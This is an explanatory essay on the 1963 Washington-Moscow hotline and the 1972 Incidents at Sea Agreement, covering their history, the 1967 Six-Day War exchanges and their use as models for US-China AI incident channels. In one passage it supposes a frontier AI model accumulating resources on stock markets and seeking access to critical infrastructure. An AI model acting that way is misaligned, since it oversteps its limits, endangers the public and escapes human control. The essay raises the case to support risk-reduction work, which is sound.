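# The 1963 Hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as Templates for AI

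## What were the two agreements, and why do people look to them for AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the 1963 hotline, a direct communication link between Washington and Moscow, for use in emergencies. Their representatives signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Each capital got a terminal with teletype machines, which send and print typed text, and each government agreed to keep its own end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The US State Department's account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, quotes an American working paper from December 1962 whose drafters had in mind a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The agreement covers cable routes, equipment and who pays for what, but does not limit any weapons.

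While the hotline is for talking once an emergency has begun, the Incidents at Sea Agreement is meant to stop everyday encounters between American and Soviet warships and military aircraft, on or over the high seas, from turning into one. In the late 1960s, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ships of the two navies bumped one another and both sides made threatening movements. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It is a set of encounter rules, which govern how military units behave and signal when they operate close together. Captains must avoid collisions, use accepted international signals and keep out of the other side's formations. They may not stage mock attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. The two navies pass information about incidents through their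 attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and meet once a year to review the agreement.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Both agreements are confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals to reduce misunderstandings or accidents. Unlike arms control in its narrower sense, they don't limit the forces either side may have.

The Moscow summit of May 1972 produced an example of each, signed a day apart. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit either navy's ships or weapons. On 26 May the two governments signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on strategic offensive arms, which was to last five years. It essentially froze the number of long-range missile launchers at existing levels, according to the summary reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

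People use the terms "arms control", "risk reduction" and "confidence-building" inconsistently. President Kennedy (1963), announcing the hotline, called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament." The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Introduction and Basic Concepts* reserves "arms control" for agreements that regulate military potential and puts measures against accident and misunderstanding under "risk reduction", though a companion text from the same consortium says that arms control has no universal definition. Conversely, UNODA's *Military CBMs*, a catalogue from the United Nations disarmament office, includes caps on the number of weapons in use among its confidence-building measures. For a government deciding whether to sign, the important question is whether it must give up or cap any capability, and neither the hotline nor the sea agreement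 requires that.

### How a war can start by mistake

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Unintended escalation can begin with an event that one side never meant to cause, such as a collision, a stray missile, or a junior officer exceeding orders. The other side has to guess the intention behind the event. If it guesses hostility, it puts forces on alert or shoots back. The first side knows it meant no harm, so it sees that response as unprovoked aggression and has a reason to respond as well.

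*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) explains why policymakers in the early 1960s took the risk of accidental war seriously. A nuclear exchange would be so devastating that a deliberate one seemed unlikely, so war seemed more likely to start through accident or misreading. The American working paper of December 1962 made the same case. It noted how easily one government can see provocation where the other intended none, or take an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, and warned that a mistaken assessment in a crisis can produce a fast and disproportionate response.

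At sea, a ship's commander has to guess the other side's intent and may have very little time to do it. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the naval historian Moss notes that American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile *intent* as well as hostile acts. In February 2017, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and a speed above 500 knots. An aircraft at that speed covers a nautical mile in about seven seconds, so a captain who starts to worry when it is five miles out has roughly half a minute to decide whether the pilot is showing off. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says the negotiators had this situation in mind, where a ship or aircrew commander makes a misstep at a tense moment and the other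 side takes it for an act of war.

The two agreements break this sequence at different points. Encounter rules make the initial event rarer, and they should also make an odd manoeuvre easier to interpret, because both crews know what normal conduct looks like. A hotline works only after that event, by shortening the period of guessing, provided that the leader who receives a message believes it. Neither would help much against a state that wants war. UNODA says that confidence-building measures can succeed only if the states concerned share a desire to avoid escalation or conflict.

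### "Cheap, technical and reversible"

The case for copying these agreements rests largely on the claim that confidence-building measures are cheap, technical and reversible, so rivals who trust each other very little can adopt them now and lose almost nothing if they fail. Each of these terms needs a more precise definition, because each is true in one sense and doubtful in another.

"Cheap" here refers to low financial and military costs, and leaves out political ones. UNODA describes the financial costs of such measures as "usually modest", and the original hotline fits that description, with two terminals, one telegraph circuit by wire and another by radio. The military cost of the Incidents at Sea Agreement was a little higher, because captains gave up mock attacks and other ways of harassing a rival, but no ship lost any ability to fight. A leader may lose much support at home for being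 seen to deal with an adversary, and UNODA expects governments to adopt practical measures when the likely rewards outweigh the political costs.

A "technical" agreement is one that specialists can negotiate without their leaders first settling the larger quarrel. The sea agreement is the best evidence that this is possible. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, reports that naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, and credits the practical character of the talks and their distance from political attention. But the specialists first had to wait more than two and a half years for political approval, from March 1968, when Washington proposed talks, to November 1970, when Moscow accepted. They also left a hard question open. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between units, but the US Navy did not. Moss writes that the Soviet side gave way on a promise that the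 two could come back to the issue, which was still unresolved 45 years later.

"Reversible" means that a state can leave without lasting loss. A government that scraps missiles and regrets it needs years to build new ones, while one that stops answering a hotline still has the same forces. The hotline therefore seems reversible as far as forces go, but a state can lose other things by leaving an agreement. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a run of incidents in the Barents Sea, American naval leaders considered postponing that year's review meeting under the sea agreement. Winkler recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call the delay a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole accord. The meeting went ahead. A state that leaves may therefore do so easily but struggle to get the same terms back. It also can't take back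 what it has told the other side about a faulty ship or a faulty AI system.

### Three kinds of AI trouble

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, drew the comparison in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), an article in the online publication Lawfare that proposes a link covering both civilian and military AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used the phrase "nuclear-hotline-style" for the channel in its headline.

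The two agreements appeal as templates for AI partly because of their records. The hotline has stayed in operation since 1963, through good and bad relations between Washington and Moscow. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, judge that the procedures of the 1972 agreement "proved invaluable" in making confrontations between the two forces fewer and less severe. According to UNODA, such confidence-building measures do not require rivals to be equally strong or to agree about the danger, which is useful because two governments may rate the risks of AI quite differently. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy, so arms control of the 1972 kind is hard to apply to AI. However, UNODA also warns that confidence-building measures are specific to their situation, and that one that raised trust between some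 rivals may fail between others. Whether the templates transfer to AI is therefore an open question, and the answer probably differs for each of the three problems to which people would apply them.

**An AI incident** is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through malfunction, misuse, theft or unintended action. The main concern is *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, so its makers cannot list in advance everything it might do. Ruhl imagines China learning that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained such a model, and that it has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and seeking access to critical infrastructure. Beijing might then want to reach Washington within minutes.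 The 1963 hotline is the obvious template, but the two governments used it to discuss their own forces and those of their allies, whereas the AI system in this example belongs to neither government.

**A military AI accident** happens when a military system that relies on AI does something its own side did not intend. Many of the cases people discuss involve an *autonomous system*, a machine such as an uncrewed ship or aircraft that selects some of its actions without a human directing each one. In Ruhl's example, an American autonomous system malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that nobody ordered what the machine is doing. Such an event can also count as an AI incident if the harm is serious, but it deserves separate treatment because it occurs where armed forces meet, which makes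 the 1972 rules a possible model alongside the hotline. Ruhl reports that the US National Security Commission on AI suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" based on the 1972 agreement, and that a study from the Center for a New American Security developed the idea with money from a fund that Ruhl manages. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition between the two countries. One difficulty in applying the 1972 rules to autonomous systems is that they were written for captains and pilots, who can read a signal and reconsider a manoeuvre.

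A dispute over compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, can arise without any accident. Suppose Washington bars the sale of its best AI chips to Chinese firms, saying they would strengthen China's armed forces. Beijing takes the ban as an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy and cuts exports of a metal that American chipmakers need. Beijing may be misreading Washington's motives, but it knows the ban was deliberate, so an emergency message would have little to correct. Ruhl counts it as an advantage that the two countries could adopt the Cold War measures without immediately taking up chip export controls. The proposal comes closest to compute when it suggests that each side might notify the other of major AI training runs. A rival would then learn how the chips were being used, but the two countries would still have to settle who may buy them.

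## How did the 1963 hotline work, and did it help in crises?

Washington and Moscow used the hotline in eleven known episodes of the Cold War, but historians have easy access to the messages from only one, the Six-Day War of June 1967. Most of the evidence on whether the hotline helped therefore comes from some twenty short messages sent over six days and a few recollections by people who used it later.

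### From a 1958 proposal to a working line

In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed to officials in Washington a direct link with Moscow. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that Gorkin raised the idea in 1960 with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and with John F. Kennedy, who was then running for president. Both men were interested. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted Kennedy to suggest a telephone line at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but nobody brought it up there.

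In 1962 both governments proposed a version of the idea at the Geneva disarmament talks, where it stalled. The official history printed with the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963) suggests that this was partly because Moscow had included better communications in its programme for general and complete disarmament and would not separate them from the rest.

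The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both leaders the danger of slow communication. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through their embassies, and Miller cites an account in which some messages took many hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams home through Western Union, and its diplomats later recalled hoping that the messenger wouldn't dawdle on his way to the office. At one point Khrushchev replied over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Kennedy's advisers also had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which reflected Soviet intentions. A faster line would have let Kennedy ask Khrushchev what he meant, though it would not have prevented the contradiction.

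The American working paper of 12 December 1962 offered the link without the wider disarmament programme. It listed several measures against accidental war and said that governments could adopt them as a group or one at a time. It also said there was no need to specify in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link. Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. The two sides signed the memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

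### Teleprinters, cables and codes

The hotline carried text, although many people imagine it as a red telephone. Simon and Simon explain that the planners dropped the original idea of a voice line because they feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A written message would give each leader time to consider a reply.

The annex to the memorandum specified two circuits between Washington and Moscow. The first was a telegraph wire through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki that could carry messages in both directions at once. The second was a radio circuit through Tangier, which operators used to coordinate their work and which carried the leaders' messages if the wire failed. In 1965, a farmer in Finland cut the cable while ploughing.

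Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. Moscow therefore gave Washington four sets of teleprinter equipment for Russian, and Washington gave Moscow four sets for English, each with a year's supply of spare parts. American documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived at 10:15 a.m. on 8 June 1967. A translator gave a sight translation at 10:28, and President Lyndon Johnson had it three minutes later. The final official translation followed at 12:35 p.m., so Johnson had only rougher versions for two hours.

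The two governments encoded their messages with machines that the United States supplied and the Soviet Union paid for. Each government prepared the key tapes that the other needed to decode the messages it received. American officials gave their tapes to the Soviet embassy in Washington, which sent them to Moscow, and the Soviet tapes went to Washington through the American embassy in Moscow.

In the memorandum, the two governments set no timetable for testing the line and left maintenance and operating instructions to agencies that each side would designate. They promised to deliver messages promptly but not to answer them. This gap matters more between Washington and Beijing, because Beijing has at times not answered American calls.

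The memorandum divides the costs without giving a total. Moscow paid to lease the wire from Moscow to Helsinki, Washington paid to lease the wire from London to Washington, and they split the cost of the stretch between Helsinki and London equally. Each side paid for the messages it sent on the radio circuit. The two sides exchanged teleprinters free of charge.

In September 1971 the two sides agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, and these began working in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax, which was in service by 1986. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984), fax let leaders exchange messages far more quickly than by teletype and send maps, charts and drawings. Maps are useful when leaders need to know where a ship or a missile is. Email was added on 1 January 2008, and Simon and Simon report that the link later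 gained chat and video.

In 1971 the two governments signed a second agreement alongside the satellite one, often called the Accidents Agreement. The original memorandum had left it entirely to the leaders to decide when an event was serious enough for a message. The Accidents Agreement, as Miller summarises it, specified some of those circumstances and called on each side to use the hotline to notify the other of military activities it might misunderstand, such as missile launches. This leaves less to judgement during a crisis. An official who has just learned of an embarrassing accident has reason to wait for more facts, but a list agreed in calmer times makes waiting harder to defend. In 1987 the two governments also set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital staffed around the clock. These came to handle the notifications required by various arms control agreements,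 so the hotline could remain a channel for leaders.

### Schelling's argument for talking to an enemy

Schelling argued that the hotline could help limit or stop a war as well as prevent one. Two nuclear powers at war may both want to keep it limited, but a limit only works if both sides know where it is.

Adversaries may find a limit on a war without speaking. Schelling called this *tacit bargaining*: each side watches what the other does and refrains from doing, and infers a rule. It works best when the limit is conspicuous, like a coastline or the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and badly when the limit is a matter of degree. If a government fires three missiles and means to stop, the other side cannot tell whether it has stopped or is reloading. In a 1957 essay that Miller quotes, Schelling warned that the next war might not produce such limits in time "unless explicit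 negotiation can take place."

But war is also when negotiation is hardest. The two sides' interests have diverged sharply, neither knows what the other is thinking, and the normal channels may have closed. The enemies would therefore need a communication link set up beforehand. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) Schelling applied the same reasoning to ending a war. He thought that a general nuclear war would very likely begin reluctantly or by accident, and that both governments might then want to stop almost at once. Neither could safely stop alone, so they would have to agree on terms while the fighting continued. He also saw a smaller benefit in peacetime, because building the link showed each government that the other took the danger seriously.

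Schelling himself saw a problem with speed, and wrote of the "mischievous influence of haste". Miller adds that some disputes end more easily if the parties leave things vague, because a leader can then back down without admitting it. The equipment was a more basic problem. In 1983 a Harvard group warned that the hotline might not survive any but the most limited nuclear exchange. In 1991 the Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball similarly concluded that the link had not been designed to work in a war. If they were right, the hotline was likely to fail in the situation for which Schelling's argument is strongest. It has never been tested in such a war, so the evidence from its use bears only on the more modest claim that a direct line helps leaders to manage a crisis before they are at war with each other.

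### Six days in June 1967

Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria from 5 to 10 June 1967. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria while the United States supported Israel, so the war risked drawing the two superpowers into a fight with each other.

Neither Kosygin nor Johnson used the hotline in the three weeks before the war. On 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as an act of war. The two leaders exchanged letters on 27 and 28 May, but sent them through ordinary diplomatic channels. Simon and Simon take Moscow's silence on the hotline as evidence that it was making little effort to prevent the war. Johnson didn't use the line either, although his appeal of 28 May had gone unanswered.

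The hotline's first substantive message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war. Until then the two governments had used the line once a year to exchange New Year's greetings, according to *Hot Line*, a history on the website The Liberty Incident. When Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, he had the line extended to the White House. In the message, Kosygin urged the United States to "exert appropriate influence on the Government of Israel." Johnson promised in his reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, to use all his influence to end the fighting, and pointed to the United Nations Security Council, which was to meet within the hour.

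Simon and Simon doubt that this was an emergency message. Everything in it could have waited a few hours, and Rusk had already written to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at 5:25 that morning. Kosygin mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. He had inspected the hotline equipment before the war and remarked that it might be needed soon. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted the message in advance to gain time for its allies. Their case is circumstantial, and they concede that Soviet leaders may not have known how the battle was going.

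On 6 June the hotline was much faster than the rest of Soviet diplomacy. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had apparently settled its terms overnight, but Kosygin sent them about ten hours later, when the American and Soviet ambassadors at the United Nations were already deadlocked. Johnson's answer reached Moscow too late to change the Soviet position before the ambassadors met again, so the American ambassador delivered its contents himself. A Soviet deputy foreign minister then telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. The ambassadors agreed on a cease-fire resolution that afternoon, and Johnson already knew of it when Kosygin told him over the hotline. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor place to negotiate, and that leaders gain little from a fast link if their diplomats receive instructions slowly.

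The same exchange did correct a false belief. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press had repeated the charge. Johnson objected in his message to Kosygin, writing "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. However, Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry. Johnson complained again the next day, and American diplomats kept rebutting the charge after Moscow had dropped it.

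#### The notice about USS Liberty

The hotline helped most clearly on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet ordered eight armed aircraft from two carriers to defend her, and for a time their pilots had authority to destroy the attackers. Anyone who thought the United States was already fighting for Israel could easily have mistaken those aircraft for an attack on Egypt.

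At 11:17 a.m. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Moscow received the message seven minutes later. Kosygin replied at 12:20 p.m. that he had passed it on to President Nasser of Egypt. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow remarked that the link existed partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents".

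Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's collection show that an American official telephoned the same warning to the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin still learned of the attack from the hotline, so its advantage was that it reached the man who could act on the news. The documents also show that Johnson's message was out of date when he sent it, because the fleet's commander had signalled "Recall all strikes" to the carriers at 10:40. Johnson gave the purpose of the flights as investigation and did not mention that the pilots had earlier been authorized to use force. No harm followed, but a leader can only pass on what he knows about his own forces, and his information may lag behind their movements.

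#### Kosygin's threat and the Sixth Fleet

On the morning of 10 June, Israel was still advancing in Syria, and Moscow had just broken off diplomatic relations with Israel. Kosygin sent a message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had it by 9:05. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the steps it considered necessary, "including military", and the two superpowers might clash with catastrophic results.

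In the White House Situation Room, Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, checked that the Russian text of the hotline message really contained the word "military", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He could check because the hotline was designed for each side to write in its own language. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Thompson and the CIA director, Richard Helms, agreed. McNamara later wrote that Johnson thought the moment called for a tough stance and ordered the fleet closer to the Syrian coast "to signal our determination". The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* lists a telegram in which the Joint Chiefs passed on McNamara's telephoned instructions, with a copy to the fleet.

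Johnson's messages contained no threat of their own. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire and did not intend to occupy Damascus, and asked for Soviet help reaching the Syrian government, with which Washington no longer had relations. Kosygin objected that Johnson's information about Israel halting its operations was "not borne out", but he contacted Damascus. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Kosygin's second message left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's first left Washington, which allowed little time for reflection even though the medium had been chosen to slow leaders down.

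The fighting stopped that day, and scholars disagree about how much credit the hotline deserves. Ball thought the exchange of warnings and reassurance might have prevented a confrontation. Miller judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at a critical moment, and notes that the crisis eased partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted. Simon and Simon credit the calm American response. They also describe a drawback of the hotline's speed. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to meet an American official for lunch and find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had already exchanged messages by the time the two met. If the exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leadership would have decided what to do without information that might have restrained it.

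I doubt that these readings exclude one another.

 Kosygin's threat raised the danger, and the same line let Johnson answer it within the hour.

#### Counting the messages

Ruhl classes 85.7 per cent of the 1967 messages as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. Those shares fit a total of 21 messages, divided into 18, one and two. They don't fit Miller's total of 20, because each message would then count for 5 per cent.

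The record supports Miller's count of 20 messages. The State Department's note gives the same total, and Simon and Simon break it down into 19 messages between the leaders and Rusk's telegram to Gromyko, which the Americans retransmitted over the line on 5 June. Their daily account also gives 19 messages between the leaders: two on 5 June, four on the 6th, two on the 7th, five on the 8th, none on the 9th and six on the 10th.

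The correction barely changes the percentages, which are a weak guide to the hotline's effect in any case. Counting messages gives Kosygin's redundant note about the cease-fire resolution the same weight as his threat of military action. The count also sorts messages by their apparent purpose, but a message meant to calm the other side may fail to do so.

### Later uses, and two doubtful cases

During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow. He wrote in his memoirs that its purpose was "to keep up the pressure". Washington and Moscow used the line again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. President Carter said the message he sent over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest of his presidency. Miller concludes from such cases that the hotline is only a conduit, which leaders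 can use to reassure, press or deceive.

A tough message can be a proper use of the hotline. If Moscow had underestimated how seriously Carter took the invasion, a blunt warning could have corrected the mistake. But the hotline's planners wanted a way to explain accidents and clear up misunderstandings, and Kissinger's message did neither.

In November 1983, Soviet officials reportedly feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real attack. Neither side is known to have used the hotline during the exercise. Even with better equipment, someone has to realise that there is a misunderstanding before they can correct it. NATO governments knew that they were only rehearsing, so they had little reason to send an explanation, while a worried Soviet leader would have had to ask the suspected attacker whether an attack was coming.

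On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went off course, apparently towards Hamburg, and crashed in Finland. Moscow is supposed to have used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake. If true, this would be the best example of the hotline working as intended, but the evidence is too weak to count it as a success. Ball included the case in his study, apparently relying on a report in a British tabloid, and little other evidence has come to light.

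### Why the effect is so hard to measure

It is impossible to say what the hotline achieved in June 1967, because nobody knows how the same week would have gone without it. Kosygin might have sent his threat through an embassy instead. Johnson might then have had half a day to think before answering, or Soviet forces might have moved during that time.

Comparing many crises does not settle whether a hotline helps. Governments that are already becoming more cautious may be more willing to set one up and also more likely to resolve their disputes peacefully, which would make the hotline look more effective than it is. A comparison could also understate its effect, because leaders keep the line for the worst moments, so the crises in which they use it will be more dangerous than the others.

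The documents are also a poor sample. Washington has never published an official list of the occasions on which the two sides used the line. Officials may withhold messages that would embarrass them, but they may also withhold a success that would reveal how close an accident had come to disaster. The public record could therefore make the line look either more or less useful than it was. JTA's *Readers Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968), for example, summarised an article on the 1967 war, based on interviews with participants, which said the two sides had used the line five times and emphasised Soviet pressure. The declassified file contains four times as many messages, including the cooperative exchange over the Liberty.

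The gaps in the Soviet record may be permanent. Simon and Simon note that the Politburo recorded its decisions but not the arguments behind them, that some papers may no longer exist, and that Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents with later readers in mind. The participants' own praise should also be read with caution. Two weeks after the war, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had helped to ease the situation, but Simon and Simon find that the record only partly supports this.

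Ruhl suggests running experimental war games in which researchers randomly give a hotline to some teams but not others. He says a game with 100 to 200 players would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers could then compare crises with and without a hotline, which the historical record doesn't let them do, though players who know that no one will die may behave differently from a president in a real crisis.

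Defenders of the hotline don't think they need to wait for that evidence. Miller calls the link a desirable insurance policy, and Ball argued in 1991 that an improved one would cost almost nothing, while its value in a nuclear exchange would be incalculable. Ruhl has put illustrative numbers on the argument. He assumes a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, a limited war that kills a million people, and an all-out war that kills a billion. A limited war has a 20 per cent chance of becoming an all-out one, and a hotline that survives the first attacks lowers that chance by one part in a thousand, to 19.98 per cent. The expected number of lives saved each year is then:

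0.01 × 0.0002 × (1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000) ≈ 2,000

The inputs are guesses, but the result shows why a very small effect could justify the expense. The result applies to a hotline that works *during* a nuclear war, and the existing link may not.

The calculation also depends on the hotline making escalation less likely. If it raised the risk by the same tiny amount, the same arithmetic would give 2,000 additional deaths a year, which the equipment's low price would not justify. Ruhl accepts that the direction of the effect is uncertain, but the events of 1967 give some reason to think the hotline lowers the risk. Kosygin had other ways to threaten, and Moscow had issued a veiled public warning the evening before his message of 10 June. Johnson had fewer ways to explain quickly and privately to Kosygin why armed American aircraft were heading towards Egypt. He first tried telephoning a Soviet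 diplomat in Washington, but an hour later the explanation had not reached Kosygin.

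## What did the Incidents at Sea Agreement require, and did it make encounters safer?

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships deliberately got in each other's way. A ship that followed a rival's fleet closely could photograph its equipment, listen to its radio traffic and, if war came, report where to aim. The fleet's commander wanted to drive the follower away but could not shoot, so his captains cut across its bow or pushed against its side until it turned away, a tactic sailors call shouldering. Crews also aimed guns at ships they did not intend to hit, and pilots flew low over masts.

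### Collisions before 1972

Until about 1960, the dangerous encounters were mostly in the air. The United States sent aircraft along the Soviet border, and for a time across it, to gather intelligence. Redden and Saunders cite a count of more than 200 American airmen lost, but they think these incidents were unlikely to escalate. Each involved a few planes in a known place, and ground controllers directed the pilots, so commanders had time to think.

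Commanders at sea had less control. According to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, David Winkler, the historian who has written most about the agreement, attributes the incidents to the naval build-up that Admiral Gorshkov directed after the Cuban missile crisis. By the late 1960s Soviet squadrons were meeting American ones in many parts of the world, often with many ships close together, and one collision could draw in the others.

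In May 1967, Soviet warships tried to disrupt flight operations on the carrier USS Hornet in the Sea of Japan. The destroyer USS Walker, operating with Hornet, moved to block them, and Soviet ships collided with Walker on two successive days. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, treats the collisions as part of the climax of nearly a decade of such encounters, though he dates them a year late. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea and crashed into the water while attempting another, killing its whole crew. A Soviet commander who lost contact with a bomber near an American carrier could easily have concluded that the carrier had shot it down.

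The United States had proposed talks two months before the Essex crash, but the Soviet Union had not yet accepted. The harassment then eased without an agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked fall in maritime incidents from late 1968 through 1969, and count American complaints as one of several causes. Incidents rose again in 1970, starting with Okean 70, a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels. Smith mentions collisions involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971. The earlier lull makes the agreement's effect harder to judge, because incidents had already dropped sharply once without it.

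### What the negotiators left out

American officials did not expect Moscow's acceptance in November 1970. A Soviet interpreter later said privately that one reason for it was naval leaders' worry that some of their young captains, far from home and close to American ships, lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for the job. Redden and Saunders add that the Soviet Union by then had as much to lose from harassment as the United States did. Its intelligence ships were working off both American coasts, and its large merchant fleet had little protection from American warships.

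The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May, just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow. The visit helped the naval staffs who ran the talks by giving them a political deadline. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, was sure of a deal once Nixon had accepted the Soviet invitation because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits," as Winkler quotes him in a 2023 piece for the U.S. Naval Institute.

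The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving things out, including the fixed minimum distance that Moscow had wanted. A fixed distance would have made violations easier to prove, since a radar plot can show whether a ship came within, say, 500 yards. But it would also have kept American aircraft from flying close enough to photograph Soviet ships, and a captain might have assumed that any approach outside the limit was allowed. The two sides assigned a joint committee to study whether fixed distances would be workable.

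They also left out rules for submerged submarines, and Smith reports that the United States insisted on this. Surface ships avoid one another by being visible and predictable, but a submarine on patrol depends on the other side not knowing where it is. A duty to signal or to keep a set distance would have defeated its purpose, so underwater collisions remained possible.

### The text, article by article

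The agreement took effect the day it was signed, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. Neither side had to wait for legislative approval, because Warner signed for the President and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier.

Article I defines "ships" as warships and naval auxiliaries, such as supply and intelligence vessels. It defines "aircraft" as manned military aircraft, which excludes drones.

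Under Article II, each government must instruct its captains to follow the Rules of the Road, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Seafarers already had a set of these regulations, adopted in 1960, and Article III cites one of its rules by number. American and Soviet captains had a duty to avoid collisions before 1972, although Pedrozo argues that Article II was necessary because the regulations then under negotiation did not come into force until 1977. The agreement added a promise by each government to the other that it would order its own officers to comply.

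Article III, the core of the agreement, sets rules for ships. Ships operating close together must keep well clear of one another. A ship near the other side's formation may not hinder its movements, and formations may not manoeuvre through busy waters where internationally recognised traffic lanes apply. A ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and must not "embarrass" the ship it is watching, which at sea means forcing it into an awkward or unsafe manoeuvre. It must also act early, so that the other captain doesn't have to guess what it will do.

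The same article bars crews from simulating an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. They also may not launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge, which could blind the people steering. Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions by flag, sound or light, and ships exercising with submerged submarines must warn others nearby. Approaching ships must keep clear of any ship that is launching or landing aircraft, or taking on fuel and supplies under way.

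Article IV requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. The article sets no minimum distance, so a pilot who flies straight past a destroyer at mast height can claim to have met the requirement for caution.

Under Article V, ships must signal when they intend to start launching or landing aircraft, and aircraft flying in darkness should show navigation lights whenever feasible. Article VI requires each side, as a rule, to broadcast a warning three to five days before dangerous planned activities, such as a missile test or live gunnery. It also encourages the two navies to use signals more. During the first year, they developed their own set of signals, which let captains without a common language tell each other what they intended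 to do.

Articles VII to X set out how the agreement should run:

- **Article VII.** The navies exchange information about collisions, damage and "other incidents at sea" through their attachés, and the article does not define an incident.
- **Article VIII.** The agreement lasts three years and then renews itself for three more each time, unless one side gives six months' notice that it is leaving.
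- **Article IX.** The two sides meet within a year of signing and annually after that to review how the agreement is working.
- **Article X.** A joint committee considers further practical measures, including the question of fixed distances.

The agreement gives no outsider a role in settling disputes, although Redden and Saunders call the consultations an "arbitration mechanism". A navy with a complaint can only raise it with the other navy and wait to see whether the behaviour changes.

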